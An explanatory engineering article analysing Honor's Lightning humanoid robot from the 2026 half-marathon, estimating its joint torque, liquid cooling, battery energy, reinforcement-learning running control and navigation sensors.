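Honor calls its actuator an integrated joint module. An engineer on the robot team said Honor developed it independently and that its peak torque reached 400 N·m (Liu and Hu, 2026, *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids*). Putting the motor, gearbox and electronics in one housing reduces the number of cables and connectors, which can shake loose in a running robot, and lets a crew replace the whole unit when something fails, but it also puts several heat sources close together.

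Liu and Hu attribute the 400 N·m to the module's motor, but it is almost certainly the torque after the gearbox, since a motor small enough for a robot's leg could not produce that much alone. The engineer did not say which joint the figure applies to. The knees and the hip joints that swing the thighs need the most torque, so the largest modules are probably there.

A simple example shows roughly what 400 N·m allows. A 50 kg robot weighs about 490 newtons. If it pushes on the ground with 2.5 times its weight, or about 1,226 newtons, and the line of that force passes 0.2 m from the knee, the knee must supply about 245 N·m. The factor of 2.5 is reasonable for the peak of each push because the average push at four steps a second is 1.8 times the robot's weight, and a force that rises and falls smoothly peaks at about 1.5 times its average.

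The result depends heavily on the assumed knee bend and weight. If the thigh and shin are equally long, a lever arm of 0.2 m corresponds to a knee bend of about 50 degrees. At 30 degrees, the lever arm shrinks to 0.12 m and the torque to about 150 N·m, so a robot that runs on straighter legs needs much less knee torque. A heavier robot needs more. At 75 kg, the same weight as Bolt, and with the deeper bend, the knee needs about 368 N·m, which is close to the module's limit. Without knowing Lightning's weight, outsiders cannot tell whether 400 N·m left Honor a wide margin or almost none.

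Li Zheng described a landing shock of ten times the robot's weight. In a 50 kg robot, that would produce about 980 N·m at the knee if the force acted 0.2 m from the joint, more than twice what the module can supply. The robot can survive it because the shock ends before the motor has time to respond, and the gear teeth take the load. Landing on a nearly straight leg also helps, since the force then passes close to the knee. The strength needed in the gears, bearings and frame therefore can't be inferred from the motor's peak torque.

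Peak torque is also an incomplete description of a motor because it doesn't include speed, and a joint's mechanical power is its torque multiplied by its speed. In the stride calculated above, the hip turns through 60 degrees in 0.136 seconds, or about 73 revolutions a minute. A joint supplying 245 N·m at that speed would deliver almost 1.9 kilowatts.

Many motors lose torque at high speed because a spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery's. The faster it spins, the less voltage remains to drive the current that produces torque. *Explosive Output to Enhance Jumping Ability*, a paper on humanoid knees, identifies this loss as one of the limits on how high a robot can jump. It proposes a knee whose gear ratio decreases as the leg extends, so that the knee has plenty of torque when deeply bent and can still move fast near take-off.

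Running is a little easier on the knee than jumping in this respect. The ground force peaks near the middle of each push, when the knee has stopped bending but not yet begun to straighten, so the highest torque comes at low speed. Immediately afterwards, though, the knee has to straighten fast while still pushing. A complete specification would give the torque available at every speed, but Honor has released only the highest value, without saying at what speed the module reaches it or how long it can hold it.

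The continuous torque and the module's mass are also missing. Xiaomi quotes a peak torque density of 96 N·m per kilogram for CyberOne. At that density, a 400 N·m module would weigh about 4.2 kg, and four of them, for two hips and two knees, would make up a third of a 50 kg robot's mass. Modules with the same peak torque but twice the density would make up only a sixth.

A heavier motor can be a good choice because it gives off less heat for the same torque. According to a rule of thumb from De's doctoral thesis, the motor constant grows with the square root of the mass for motors of a fixed length scale, so doubling the mass halves the heat. Suppose the four main leg motors in a 50 kg robot weigh 8 kg in total, and its designers double that to 16 kg. The robot now weighs 58 kg and its legs need 16% more torque, but the motors still give off about a third less heat. Doubling their mass again,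 to 32 kg, cuts the heat by only about another fifth. This is a good reason for the huge hip and knee motors Ding noticed, and for keeping everything else on the robot light.

A peak torque of 400 N·m is high but not exceptional for a full-size humanoid. Xiaomi lists a peak torque of 300 N·m and a top speed of 3.6 km/h for CyberOne, which it presented in 2022. These are three-quarters of Lightning's peak torque and about a seventh of its racing speed. Unitree advertises about 360 N·m at the knee of its 47 kg H1, which it promoted as running at 3.3 m/s. Relative to weight, the H1's knee is stronger than Lightning's if Lightning weighs more than about 52 kg.

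Makers choose their own conditions for measuring peak torque, so differences of 10% between brands mean little. The larger gap in running speed must instead come from torque at high joint speeds, lighter legs, better control, or the ability to sustain high output for 50 minutes without overheating.

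## Cooling and batteries: keeping up power for 50 minutes

A joint module can reach its peak torque for a few seconds even if it sheds heat poorly, but the torque it can sustain for 50 minutes depends on how fast heat leaves its motor windings. That rate equals the temperature difference between the windings and the surrounding air, divided by the thermal resistance between them.

If the windings can safely reach 120 °C on a 20 °C day and the thermal resistance is 1 °C per watt, the motor can give off 100 watts of heat. Cutting the resistance to a quarter raises this to 400 watts. Because winding heat grows roughly with the square of the torque, the same motor can then sustain twice the torque. By the rule of thumb in De's thesis, a bigger motor would need about four times the mass to achieve the same gain.

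At four steps a second, each of Lightning's feet is on the ground for a little over a quarter of the time. A knee that supplies 200 N·m for a quarter of each stride and nothing for the rest averages only 50 N·m, but it heats up as much as one that supplies a steady 100 N·m.

### Why distance matters

Metal takes time to warm up, so a short run needs hardly any cooling. Honor hasn't published the heat output or mass of its leg motors, but a reasonable guess for one motor is an average of 300 watts and 2 kg of copper and steel. Warming that much metal by 1 °C takes about 860 joules, so without cooling the motor would heat up by about 0.35 °C a second.

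Running 100 metres at Lightning's half-marathon pace takes 14 seconds and would warm the motor by 5 °C. After about four and a half minutes, less than 2 km into the race, the motor would have heated from 25 °C to 120 °C. Doubling the amount of metal would only delay this until the fourth kilometre.

Yanran Ding told Scientific American that motors were already good enough for short distances, but "if you stretch it out, the cooling is the bottleneck". He considered heat management a bigger feat than the motors.

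Honor's chief robot architect, Yan Bin, likewise said heat had limited how long and how fast a humanoid could run, according to Jia.

Above about 100 °C, a motor produces substantially more heat for the same torque than it does when cold. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree, so at 120 °C a winding gives off 39% more heat than at 20 °C for the same current. The neodymium magnets common in robot motors also lose roughly 0.12% of their strength per degree. If the magnets get as hot as the windings, a motor at 120 °C produces about 80% more heat than a cold one for the same torque. This extra heat raises the temperature further, so a motor near its limit can keep getting hotter under a load that looked safe when it was cold.

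The magnets normally recover when they cool, but above a certain temperature they permanently lose some of their strength. Ordinary neodymium grades are safe up to about 80 °C, and more expensive ones up to between 120 and 180 °C. High torque makes this worse, because the windings' magnetic field can then oppose the magnets' field. Heat also ages the thin insulation on the wire, and if the insulation fails, the winding short-circuits.

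Manufacturers set thermal derating limits well below the temperatures that cause such damage. Honor has not published Lightning's limits or any temperatures from the race. It says only that the liquid cooling controls the motors' temperature rise and keeps the robot from slowing down because of overheating, as 快科技 reported in August 2026.

### Around the cooling loop

Lightning uses closed-loop liquid cooling. A pump sends coolant past the hot parts of the joint modules, where it absorbs heat, and then through a radiator, where it releases that heat before returning to the pump. Yan brought a model of the robot to a press event in July 2026 and described what it had on its back as a "liquid-cooling backpack". The radiator is presumably inside, but Honor has not released a diagram of the loop.

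A test engineer at Honor told Liu and Hu that a high-power pump moves more than four litres of coolant a minute. At four litres a minute, water carries away about 280 watts for every degree it warms. If four leg motors each gave off 300 watts, the water would come back only 4.3 °C warmer. Honor has not said which liquid it uses. A half-and-half mixture of water and antifreeze carries about 15% less heat, so it would warm by about 5 °C.

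Chinese press reports identify the pump as the HD01 from Huake Lengxin (Huake CoolCore in English), a Shanghai company, and put its flow at 6 litres a minute. The best confirmation is *From the Laboratory to the Marathon Track!* (2026), from ICARE, a clean-energy institute at Huazhong University of Science and Technology. ICARE's Chinese dean, Luo Xiaobing, leads the team that invented the pump.

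According to ICARE, the winning robot's cooling system contained the team's micropump, which Huake CoolCore has developed into the HD01 series. The pump turns at more than 20,000 revolutions a minute, is 30 mm across and weighs less than 100 grams. ICARE gives no flow rate, so the 6-litre figure comes only from the press reports. It is still compatible with Honor's figure, because makers often quote a pump's flow at low resistance, and long hoses and narrow channels reduce that flow.

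The pump can be so small because it spins fast. The pressure an impeller can produce grows with the square of its rim speed, so an impeller a third as wide has to turn three times as fast to produce the same pressure. ICARE says the HD01 spins three to six times as fast as conventional designs.

A rotor spinning that fast would soon wear out ordinary bearings. The university honoured Luo's team in 2024 for research that addressed this problem (ICARE, 2024). In the team's design, magnetic forces and the pressure of the moving liquid hold the rotor in position, so it touches nothing as it spins. ICARE also reports a shock rating of 500 times gravity, at which a 100-gram pump would briefly bear the equivalent of a 50 kg weight. Running would rarely subject the torso to shocks near that level, but a fall might.

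The pump needs little power. Pushing four litres a minute against one bar of pressure takes about 7 watts, so a pump that is only 25% efficient would draw less than 30 watts of electricity.

ICARE has an interest in crediting the victory to its dean's invention, and Huake CoolCore has an interest in selling pumps. Still, their account does not contradict Honor's. Du Xiaodi's description, "largely developed in-house" in PBS's wording, allows for a system that Honor designed around a bought pump.

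### From the copper to the air

Four litres a minute is more than enough to carry the heat, so the temperature of the motors depends mostly on how easily heat gets into the coolant and back out of it. To reach the coolant, heat has to pass from the copper windings through insulation, glue and metal. If that path had a thermal resistance of 0.2 °C per watt, the windings of a motor giving off 300 watts of heat would be 60 °C hotter than the coolant. With the coolant at 45 °C, they would be at 105 °C.

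Doubling the flow would lower the temperature of the returning coolant by only about 2 °C, though it would also slightly improve heat transfer inside the channels. Halving the thermal resistance between the copper and the coolant would make the windings 30 °C cooler. Channel placement and the materials around the windings therefore matter more than pump size, and the flow rate Honor published describes the part of the system with the most margin.

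At the cold end, the radiator has to transfer the heat to air, which holds very little heat for its volume. If fans pushed 50 litres of air through the radiator every second, each kilowatt of heat would warm that air by about 17 °C. The coolant would have to be hotter than the warmed air for heat to keep flowing.

Running at 7 m/s creates a headwind that could help with cooling. A forward-facing opening 10 cm square could take in up to 70 litres of air a second. But a backpack sits in the sheltered air behind the torso, so the radiator would need ducts or fans to get a good supply of air. Honor has not described either.

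Ding compared the system first to the liquid cooling in a high-end desktop computer, then to an air conditioner inside the computer. The first comparison is better because a pump and a radiator can only bring the coolant down towards the temperature of the surrounding air, whereas an air conditioner compresses a refrigerant and can make things colder than the air outside. A robot with this kind of cooling would therefore run hotter in August than on a mild April morning for the same effort.

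### Which motors get the coolant?

Accounts differ on how Lightning's leg motors are cooled. According to one, each of four motors in the lower limbs has its own cooling circuit, but an unnamed industry observer reported seeing no cooling lines at the knees.

Yan told reporters that the coolant covers the main heat-producing areas of the joint modules, so the system cools more than the computer or the battery in the backpack. He did not say which joints it reaches, and his description fits cooling at the hips alone or at both the hips and the knees.

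The observer and the other account may both be right about the knees. If Lightning's knee motors sit high in the thighs, as on many fast robots, the hoses would end near the hip and none would be visible at the knee. The shell could also hide the hoses. It would be odd to leave the knee motors without liquid cooling, because they provide much of the force that holds up a running robot.

The "own circuit" in the first account is probably a branch of a shared loop, since Honor's engineer mentioned only one pump. If four litres a minute split evenly among four branches, each motor would get one litre a minute, and 300 watts of heat would warm that coolant by 4.3 °C. Honor could also have sent the whole flow through the motors in series. The last motor would then receive coolant about 3 °C warmer than the first, which hardly matters.

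A single long cooling path needs more pressure from the pump, and one blockage stops the cooling everywhere. Branches need less pressure, but a pinched hose can leave one motor short of coolant while the total flow still looks normal. In both layouts, a hose from the torso to the thigh bends with the hip about 6,000 times in a half marathon at four steps a second. A leak there would drain the robot's coolant and could wet its electronics.

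### What phones contributed

People at Honor have credited different products for the robot's cooling. Du told Reuters that the robot used the same sort of cooling as Honor's phones, according to T3's *Honor used phone tech to build a record-breaking robot*. Li Zheng credited the company's gaming laptops. In August 2026, Honor staff said the robot's endurance, cooling and reliability came from the Magic line of phones, according to 杨 (2026), *荣耀闪电机器人打破400米人类纪录，获马斯克转发点赞*.

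Du's comparison describes the hardware only loosely. High-end phones usually spread their heat with a vapour chamber, a flat sealed metal box containing a little liquid. The liquid evaporates over the hot chip and condenses where the box is cooler, so it circulates without a pump. A phone also becomes unpleasant to hold if it gives off more than several watts for long, while Lightning's leg motors may have given off more than a thousand.

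Phone accessories come closer. Gizmochina's *Huawei micro pump liquid cooling case for Mate 80 series launched* (2025) describes a 299-yuan case with a small pump that circulates liquid behind the phone. Huawei had sold versions for two earlier generations of phones. The case shows that China's phone industry was already making tiny liquid pumps cheaply before the 2026 race, but it was a product of Huawei, Honor's former parent, and sits outside the phone.

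Honor could probably reuse what it knew from phones about calculating heat flow, choosing pastes and pads that conduct heat well between two surfaces, and making thin metal parts that don't leak. The high-speed pump came from a university laboratory, if ICARE is right. Phones don't have hoses that cross moving joints or channels built into a 400 N·m joint module, so Honor or its suppliers must have worked those out for the robot.

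Honor now also advertises that technology from the robot will improve its phones. The staff quoted by 杨 promised that technology proven on the track would go back into the Magic9 phones. On 20 October 2026, Honor brought Lightning to the Great Wall to meet the marathon runner Sabastian Sawe, and announced that its WIN2 phones would share core technology with the robot to maintain performance under heavy load, according to 凤凰网's *荣耀闪电机器人首次同框萨维与赵家驹，WIN2系列将搭载同源技术* (2026). Honor listed energy supply and thermal management among the technologies that help the robot run, but did not identify a part that the two products share.

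In August, IT之家 relayed a Chinese blogger's leak about the WIN2 phone that mentioned a fan and a very large battery. The robot is cooled by a liquid loop, so if the leak was accurate, the two cooling systems share at most Honor's engineering know-how.

### Fans, water and ice

Unitree, one of Honor's rivals, used fans, which are light and cheap, cannot leak, and need no hoses across the joints. But a litre of water takes up as much heat per degree as about 3,500 litres of air. To remove as much heat as Lightning's four litres of water a minute, with the same temperature rise, fans would have to move 14 cubic metres of air a minute. Air can make up some of the difference by warming up much more than the coolant does. Even so, a fan has to blow on every hot motor, or on a housing that conducts heat well from the windings, and openings that let in air also let in dust and rain.

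Some crews cooled their robots from outside, with sprays or ice. Evaporating water is a very effective coolant. About 1.5 litres would absorb all the heat from four 300-watt motors over Lightning's 50 minutes if it all evaporated on hot surfaces. But a quick spray mostly runs off the shell, and some may get into the electronics.

Ice absorbs less heat per kilogram, so a robot would need about 6 kg of it for the same job, even if the meltwater warmed to 60 °C before draining away. That is too much to carry, so crews can only apply ice during a stop. Suppose a crew packs ice around a motor whose windings are at 100 °C, with the same thermal resistance of 0.2 °C per watt between copper and housing. The motor loses heat at 500 watts at most, so cooling its 2 kg of metal by 20 °C takes more than half a minute. Without further cooling, the motor would be back at 100 °C within a minute of running,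 so ice at pit stops can help an overheated robot recover but can't keep it running fast.

A liquid cooling system's pump is light, but its coolant, hoses, radiator and channels also add weight. If they added 2 kg to a 50 kg robot, the motors would give off about 8% more heat for the same gait. That is a small drawback for a system that might double the motors' continuous torque.

Engineers accepted this tradeoff long before Honor did. SCHAFT, a company founded by former University of Tokyo researchers, won the trials of a major American robotics contest in 2013 with a humanoid that had liquid-cooled motors. Another Tokyo robot, Kengoro, let water seep through its porous metal frame and evaporate, like sweat. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin built DRACO, a two-legged robot with liquid-cooled joints. These robots showed that liquid cooling works in the laboratory or over short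 tasks, and Lightning used it for almost an hour of fast running.

Honor was not the only team to use liquid cooling in 2026. AMDT Lab, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's Guangzhou campus, is working on joints with built-in liquid cooling. Its project page, *Development of Integrated Liquid Cooling Joint Actuators for Humaniod Robot Applications*, lists Lightning and Tiangong among the many robots in the 2026 race that used this kind of technology. The lab gives no test results for its own joints. If the page is right about Tiangong, having liquid cooling cannot by itself explain Lightning's win, because Tiangong Ultra finished about 25 minutes later. The two robots' cooling may still have differed greatly in quality.

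Joint temperatures across the field had fallen from 70–80 °C in 2025 to 60 °C, according to Chenxi (2026), in *Humanoid robots breaks human marathon record! How much progress has been made?*. Yan, however, says joints easily exceed 100 °C in fast motion. Chenxi's lower figures may have been measured on the housings, which stay cooler than the windings inside, or on slower robots.

The computer and power system need cooling as well as the motors. The brokerage Shenwan Hongyuan estimates that joints produce 50–60% of a humanoid's heat, computing about 20% and the power system 12–15%, according to Zhitongcaijing's *The robot cooling market is expected to reach 18 billion by 2030*. The joints' share would be higher in a racing robot, because running faster makes the motors work harder but barely affects the computer.

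Some research on liquid cooling in humanoids deals with chips. In *A flexible thermal management method for high-power chips in humanoid robots*, Du, Ye and colleagues propose running liquid through tiny channels in a flexible base, for robots whose soft skin traps heat from their processors. Lightning has a hard shell instead, and its main cooling problem was in its legs.

### How much energy the run took

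Honor has not published the robot's energy use, but a rough estimate is possible using the cost of transport, which is the energy a machine uses divided by its weight times the distance it covers. Turned around, the formula is:

energy = cost of transport × mass × gravity × distance

Assuming a mass of 50 kg and a cost of transport of 0.5, the half marathon takes 0.5 × 50 × 9.81 × 21,097.5, or about 5.2 million joules, which is 1.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Over 3,026 seconds, that averages 1.7 kilowatts, somewhat less than an electric kettle uses.

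A cost of transport of 0.5 is good for a legged robot, though MIT's four-legged Cheetah reached about the same level while running. A human runner's is around 0.4, counting the energy from food. For Honda's ASIMO, a walking humanoid of the early 2000s, it was about 3. At ASIMO's efficiency, Lightning would have used about 9 kWh and needed nearly its own assumed weight in batteries, so its actual cost of transport must have been much lower.

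The energy is proportional to both assumptions, as the table shows. Its last two columns give the battery mass, at a typical 200 watt-hours per kilogram for a finished pack, and the rise in coolant temperature if all the power went into heating water flowing at four litres a minute.

| Mass | Cost of transport | Energy for the race | Average power | Batteries needed | Coolant rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
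| 50 kg | 0.3 | 0.9 kWh | 1.0 kW | 4 kg | 4 °C |
| 50 kg | 0.5 | 1.4 kWh | 1.7 kW | 7 kg | 6 °C |
| 50 kg | 0.8 | 2.3 kWh | 2.7 kW | 11 kg | 10 °C |
| 75 kg | 0.3 | 1.3 kWh | 1.5 kW | 6 kg | 6 °C |
| 75 kg | 0.5 | 2.2 kWh | 2.6 kW | 11 kg | 9 °C |
| 75 kg | 0.8 | 3.4 kWh | 4.1 kW | 17 kg | 15 °C |

The coolant column is an upper limit. On a flat course at a steady speed, all the energy eventually becomes heat, but some of it goes into the road at each landing, into the air through drag, and into the battery and computer. Even in the table's worst case, the pump could carry the whole load with a 15 °C rise in coolant temperature. Four kilowatts would be harder for a compact radiator to shed than for the pump to move.

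The energy formula does not include speed, though the cost of transport may change with speed. If it stayed the same, a robot that took 2 hours 40 minutes would use as much energy as Lightning but draw less than a third of the power, so it could finish on the same battery with much weaker cooling.

### Two batteries and one change

Honor has not published the capacity or voltage of Lightning's batteries either. Caixin's digest mentions only "dual-battery hot-swapping", which means changing a battery while the robot is still switched on.

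Chenxi reports that Lightning changed its battery once and ran more than 10 km on each, which is consistent with the half-marathon distance. Several Lightnings ran, and Chenxi does not specify which one this describes, but the passage is about the champion and most likely refers to it. The article also compares the winning time with an outdated human record, so its details deserve some caution.

"Dual" could mean that the robot carried two batteries at once or that it used them one after the other. Carrying two makes a hot swap simple, because one can power the robot while the crew replaces the other. The circuit between them has to keep the fuller battery from discharging into the emptier one, because the surge could cause damage. A robot with a single battery would need a small backup power source or an external cable to keep its computer running during the swap.

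By the 50 kg estimate, Lightning would have needed about 720 watt-hours for each half of the race, which a battery of around 3.6 kg could supply. That is about 16 times the 43.86 watt-hours held by the phone battery in the WIN2 leak.

Battery swaps in the 2026 race took about 10 seconds, down from three or four minutes the year before, and no longer required a restart, according to Chenxi. At its average speed, Lightning would run 70 metres in 10 seconds, so a swap lost it that distance plus whatever it lost in slowing down and speeding up again. Starting with enough battery for the whole distance would have avoided the stop, but it would have made a 50 kg robot 3.6 kg (about 7%) heavier, and its motors would have given off about 15% more heat at the start. If a swap really took only 10 seconds, stopping was probably the better choice. The old three-minute swap would have taken up 6% of Lightning's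 race time, making the heavier battery more attractive.

The battery also has to release its energy in about 25 minutes, and in bursts. If it ran at 48 volts, a common level for robots, an average of 1.7 kilowatts would require about 36 amps. Heat inside a battery grows with the square of the current, as in a motor. Drawing 72 amps half the time instead of a steady 36 would double the heat without giving the robot any more energy.

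The battery maker Sunwoda, which first showed its robot batteries in public in December 2026, described the problem similarly. Its technical head said it is difficult to make a battery that is light, has high capacity, delivers very large bursts of current and withstands constant vibration, according to 潇湘晨报's *抢滩具身智能“心脏”* (2026). Sunwoda uses cylindrical cells that carry current out along the whole edge of the electrode, which lowers their internal resistance and keeps them cooler under load.

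Sunwoda also had to change how often its battery electronics measure the current and the level at which they cut it off. Otherwise, the surge from a hard push-off could register as a short circuit and shut the robot down mid-stride. No public evidence links Sunwoda to Lightning, and the company has an interest in making robot batteries sound difficult, but its account is consistent with the physics. It suggests that Honor's experience with phone batteries would have helped more with the cells than with the protection settings, which depend on how the robot runs.

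## Running control and finding the way

During the race, Lightning's software had to keep the robot upright at about 7 m/s and steer it along the course. Engineers can build these two functions separately. On the G1 that Inami and colleagues raced, one onboard computer turned images from the head camera into a desired forward speed and turning rate. A second computer ran the learned running program, which carried out those commands. Chinese writers often call the two parts the robot's "brain" and "cerebellum", as Zhang Shiyu does in a *People's Daily* article on robot athletes (2026).

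Because the steering software is separate from the running software, a person with a joystick can replace it without changing how the robot runs. This is probably how Honor could enter both autonomous and remote-controlled Lightnings in the same race.

### What Honor has disclosed about the running

On its web page, Honor says the robot has an "in-house high-dynamic motion system" for high speed and rough ground. An Honor engineer told Liu and Hu that the robot adapts to the road in real time and controls its centre of gravity by combining several sensors with "dynamic motion control algorithms".

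These phrases would fit almost any running humanoid. Roboticists call a movement dynamic if the robot would fall over if it froze halfway through, as it would in every running step. In August 2026, Yang said the sprint version's balance control worked at the millisecond level, but Inami's G1, an off-the-shelf robot, also sent commands to its joints every millisecond.

The program that sets the joint targets usually runs more slowly. If it updated them 50 times a second, as the G1's does, Lightning would travel 14 cm between updates. If each foot is on the ground for 0.136 seconds, as in the stride calculated earlier, a program at that rate could adjust the leg only six or seven times each time it lands.

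A running robot controls its centre of gravity mainly by choosing where to put its next foot. Marc Raibert, who built hopping and running robots in the 1980s, placed the foot ahead of the hip by half the distance the body would travel while that foot was down. The leg then slowed the body during the first half of the contact and sped it up by the same amount during the second. *Chasing Stability* (2025), a paper on humanoid running, cites this simple rule as an early example of two-legged running control.

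For the stride above, that distance is about 47 cm. Landing further ahead slows the robot, and landing closer speeds it up. Raibert's rule therefore adds a correction proportional to the error in speed. With a correction of 10 cm for each metre per second of error, a robot running 0.2 m/s too fast would put its foot down 2 cm further ahead.

Honor has not said whether Lightning uses a rule like this or a learned controller, and it has not disclosed a training method, simulator or training time. The indirect evidence suggests a learned controller. Honor trained a running algorithm on a Unitree robot in 2025, and it advertises for specialists in reinforcement learning for humanoids.

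Alan Fern of Oregon State University helped build Cassie, a two-legged robot that learned to run in physics simulations. Scientific American reports that he thinks robots like Lightning likely learned to run the same way. Fern has no inside knowledge of Honor's software and is inferring this from how the field works, but the inference is strong because recent research on fast humanoid running relies heavily on the method.

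### How a robot learns to run in simulation

*A Survey* (2025), a review of robot learning in simulators, defines reinforcement learning as learning a task by interacting with an environment and receiving rewards or penalties. For a running robot, the environment is a physics simulator containing a copy of the robot with the same lengths, masses, joint limits and motor strengths.

Engineers commonly simulate thousands of copies of a robot at once, and falls in simulation damage no hardware. If 4,000 copies ran in real time for an hour, they would gather 4,000 hours of practice. Honor's reported 3,000 km of physical tests amount to only about 120 hours at race pace.

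Each copy runs the same policy, which, like the running program on the G1, is a neural network that turns sensor readings into a target angle for each joint. Its inputs typically include the angle and speed of every joint, the body's tilt and rotation, the network's previous output and the desired speed. The network's internal numbers start random, so at first the robot falls almost immediately. After each batch of attempts, the training program adjusts those numbers so that actions that led to a high reward become more likely.

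The reward is a formula that scores every moment of the run. The one below is a simplified illustration, and Honor's could be quite different:

reward = 2 × exp(−(v − 7)²) + exp(−(θ / 0.2)²) − 0.2 × H − 0.1 × F

Here v is the forward speed in metres a second and θ is the unwanted lean of the body in radians. H is the heat from all the motors in kilowatts, and F is the peak landing force as a multiple of the robot's weight. The function exp(−x²) equals 1 when x is zero and falls towards zero as x moves away from zero, so the first term is largest at 7 m/s. A fall ends the attempt, so the robot loses all the reward it could still have earned.

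Suppose one gait runs at 7 m/s with a lean of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), gives off 1.2 kilowatts of heat and lands with a force of four times the robot's weight. It scores 2.14. A gentler gait with the same lean runs at 6.8 m/s, gives off 0.9 kilowatts and lands with a force of three times the robot's weight. It scores 2.22, so training would favour it, although it would take a minute and a half longer to finish a half marathon. Without the penalties for heat and landing force, the faster gait would score higher, 2.78 to 2.70. Much of the engineering is choosing how much each term counts towards the score.

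The formula also has a flaw that would probably stop the robot from learning to run. A robot that stands still gets the full score for not leaning and practically nothing for speed. A slow walk also scores practically nothing for speed, so the robot's first clumsy steps risk a fall without raising its score. *Chasing Stability* warns that poorly shaped rewards can make learning unstable or far too slow, or produce the wrong behaviour.

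One remedy is to start with a low target speed and raise it as the robot improves. With a target of 1 m/s, the robot scores 0.74 on the speed term for standing still and 1.56 for moving at 0.5 m/s, so even a shuffle increases its reward. Another remedy is to reward the robot for staying close to a reference motion, which can come from a recording of a human runner or from a mathematical model.

A policy that runs perfectly in simulation may fall immediately on the real robot, because no simulation matches the machine exactly. During training, engineers therefore vary the friction of the ground, the mass of the body and the strength of the motors from one attempt to the next. They also tilt or roughen the ground and push the simulated robot at random moments, so the policy has to learn to run under all these conditions.

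Delays matter especially at high speed. Sensor readings take time to reach the computer, and commands take time to reach the motors. In the stride used above, Lightning's hip turns at about 440 degrees a second, so an unexpected delay of 20 milliseconds would leave the leg almost 9 degrees from its expected position.

A long race gives engineers another reason to vary motor strength during training. By the figures given earlier for neodymium magnets, a motor at 120 °C produces about 12% less torque for the same current than at 20 °C. If a policy were trained only with cold motors, the robot's legs would become weaker during the race than they had been in training.

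Finally, engineers copy the trained network to the robot and test it, usually at low speed and with a rope or frame to catch the robot if it falls. They compare the recorded movements with the simulated ones, correct the simulation and train again. Honor's many short tests would fit this pattern.

### What a long race changes in the reward

A policy for a 100-metre run hardly needs to account for energy use or heat. Over a half marathon, energy use determines the battery size or the number of stops, hard landings wear out the gears, and one overheated motor can end the run.

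The policy cannot easily learn this without help, because training programs usually give future rewards less weight than immediate ones. With a common setting, each step into the future reduces a reward's value by 1%. At 50 decisions a second, a reward two seconds away counts for about a third of its full value, and one a minute away counts for practically nothing. An uncooled motor that overheats after four minutes would therefore not affect how the robot learned to run. Attempts in simulation are also typically much shorter than four minutes. A penalty on heat at every moment lowers the reward immediately, so training can account for a breakdown that would come much later.

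The illustrative penalty formula adds up the heat of all the motors, so it treats four leg motors giving off 250 watts each the same as one giving off 550 watts and three giving off 150. In the second case the hottest motor would probably fail. To keep any one motor from overheating, engineers can instead penalise the hottest motor, or simulate the motors' temperatures and begin each attempt with some of them already warm. The heat-spreading controller that Ségas and colleagues trained for the Go2 had the same purpose.

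An energy penalty overlaps with a heat penalty, because heat from the motor windings drains the battery. It also covers the mechanical work of swinging the legs and lifting the body, and discourages a gait in which one joint pushes while another brakes. A penalty on landing force encourages the robot to sweep its foot backwards before contact and land more softly. If either penalty is too strong, the robot learns a cautious shuffle that never reaches the target speed.

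Honor has not published Lightning's reward function or said whether it included a term for temperature. Good liquid cooling would let the team set a weaker heat penalty and so get a faster gait. The cooling and the running software may have improved each other, so it is hard to divide credit for the result between them.

### From Cassie to 7 metres a second

*A Survey* traces reinforcement learning for humanoids back to 1998, when Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya taught a simulated two-joint robot to stand up from lying down. Later programs learned to walk and run in simulation, but reinforcement learning did not give the robot Cassie a robust walk in the real world until 2019.

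In 2021, Fern's group sent Cassie, a robot with two legs and no upper body, on a 5 km run. The run took 53 minutes, including restarts after two falls, one of them caused by taking a turn too fast. Jonathan Hurst, who created Cassie with colleagues at Oregon State University, believes it was the first two-legged robot to control its own running gait outdoors using reinforcement learning. He told Scientific American that perhaps six people in robotics understood what that meant. According to the magazine, teams around the world now reproduce the approach at a fraction of the cost.

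*Chasing Stability* reports on a humanoid that learned to run without human recordings. The training reward uses a control Lyapunov function, which measures how far the robot is from the desired motion. The robot earns reward for reducing that value, so the reward also covers how it recovers from errors. The paper describes the robot as the first humanoid, to its authors' knowledge, to run with a flight phase by tracking a reference motion without human data or animation.

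In *Chasing Autonomy*, Olkin, Compton and colleagues (2026) started from a single recording of a human runner. Copying the recording directly onto a robot can require impossible forces or make the feet slide, because the robot's limbs and weight differ from the runner's. The team adjusted the recording by computer until the motion stayed within the robot's physical limits, and produced a library of repeating gaits from it. They then compared several reference motions and rewards. The best combination rewarded the robot for both reaching the commanded speed and following the adjusted motion. Their G1 robot reached 3.3 m/s and ran hundreds of metres outdoors.

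The published result closest to Lightning's pace is in *Push the Limit* (October 2026). Its main robot is 1.8 m tall and has only 17 motorised joints. The policy learned from 268 seconds of human motion (standing, turning, walking and running) adapted to the robot's body. The policy received no estimate of the robot's speed, so it avoided the kind of faulty estimate that Inami and colleagues had to replace on their G1.

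A lightened version of the robot, commanded to run at 7 m/s, covered 100 metres on an athletics track in 14 seconds. The team measured the distance with a tape and timed the run from video. If they rounded to the nearest second, the average speed was between 6.9 and 7.4 m/s. A second robot, 1.36 m tall, weighing 40 kg and trained with the same method, took 22 seconds.

| Robot | Distance | Speed |
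|---|---|---|
| Cassie, 2021 | 5 km | 1.6 m/s on average, including restarts |
| G1, Olkin and colleagues | hundreds of metres | up to 3.3 m/s |
| G1, Inami and colleagues | 1.5 km | 3.2 m/s on average |
| 17-joint humanoid, *Push the Limit* | 0.1 km | 7.1 m/s on average |
| Lightning, April 2026 | 21.1 km | 7.0 m/s on average |

By October 2026, a known training method could make a suitable humanoid run at Lightning's average speed, which Lightning had kept up over 211 times the distance six months earlier. This supports Fern's opinion, which Smithsonian magazine also reports, that the race reflected Chinese hardware manufacturing more than a scientific advance. The evidence is not conclusive, because a gait that works for 14 seconds may produce far too much heat or be too rough to sustain for 50 minutes. Honor may have done good work on that problem without publishing it.

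### The sensors that located the robot

To steer itself, a robot must determine where it is, which way it is facing and where to go. Honor says only that Lightning uses several sensors for "autonomous perception and navigation". The names of the parts come from suppliers and the trade press.

According to Gasgoo's *HONOR Robots Win Half-Marathon, Supply Chain "Steps Into the Spotlight"*, Lightning carried a JT128 lidar from the Chinese company Hesai. A lidar measures the distance to objects by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. The JT128 is a small model made for robots, and it scans in every direction. Hesai (2026) also says the winning robot used a JT128.

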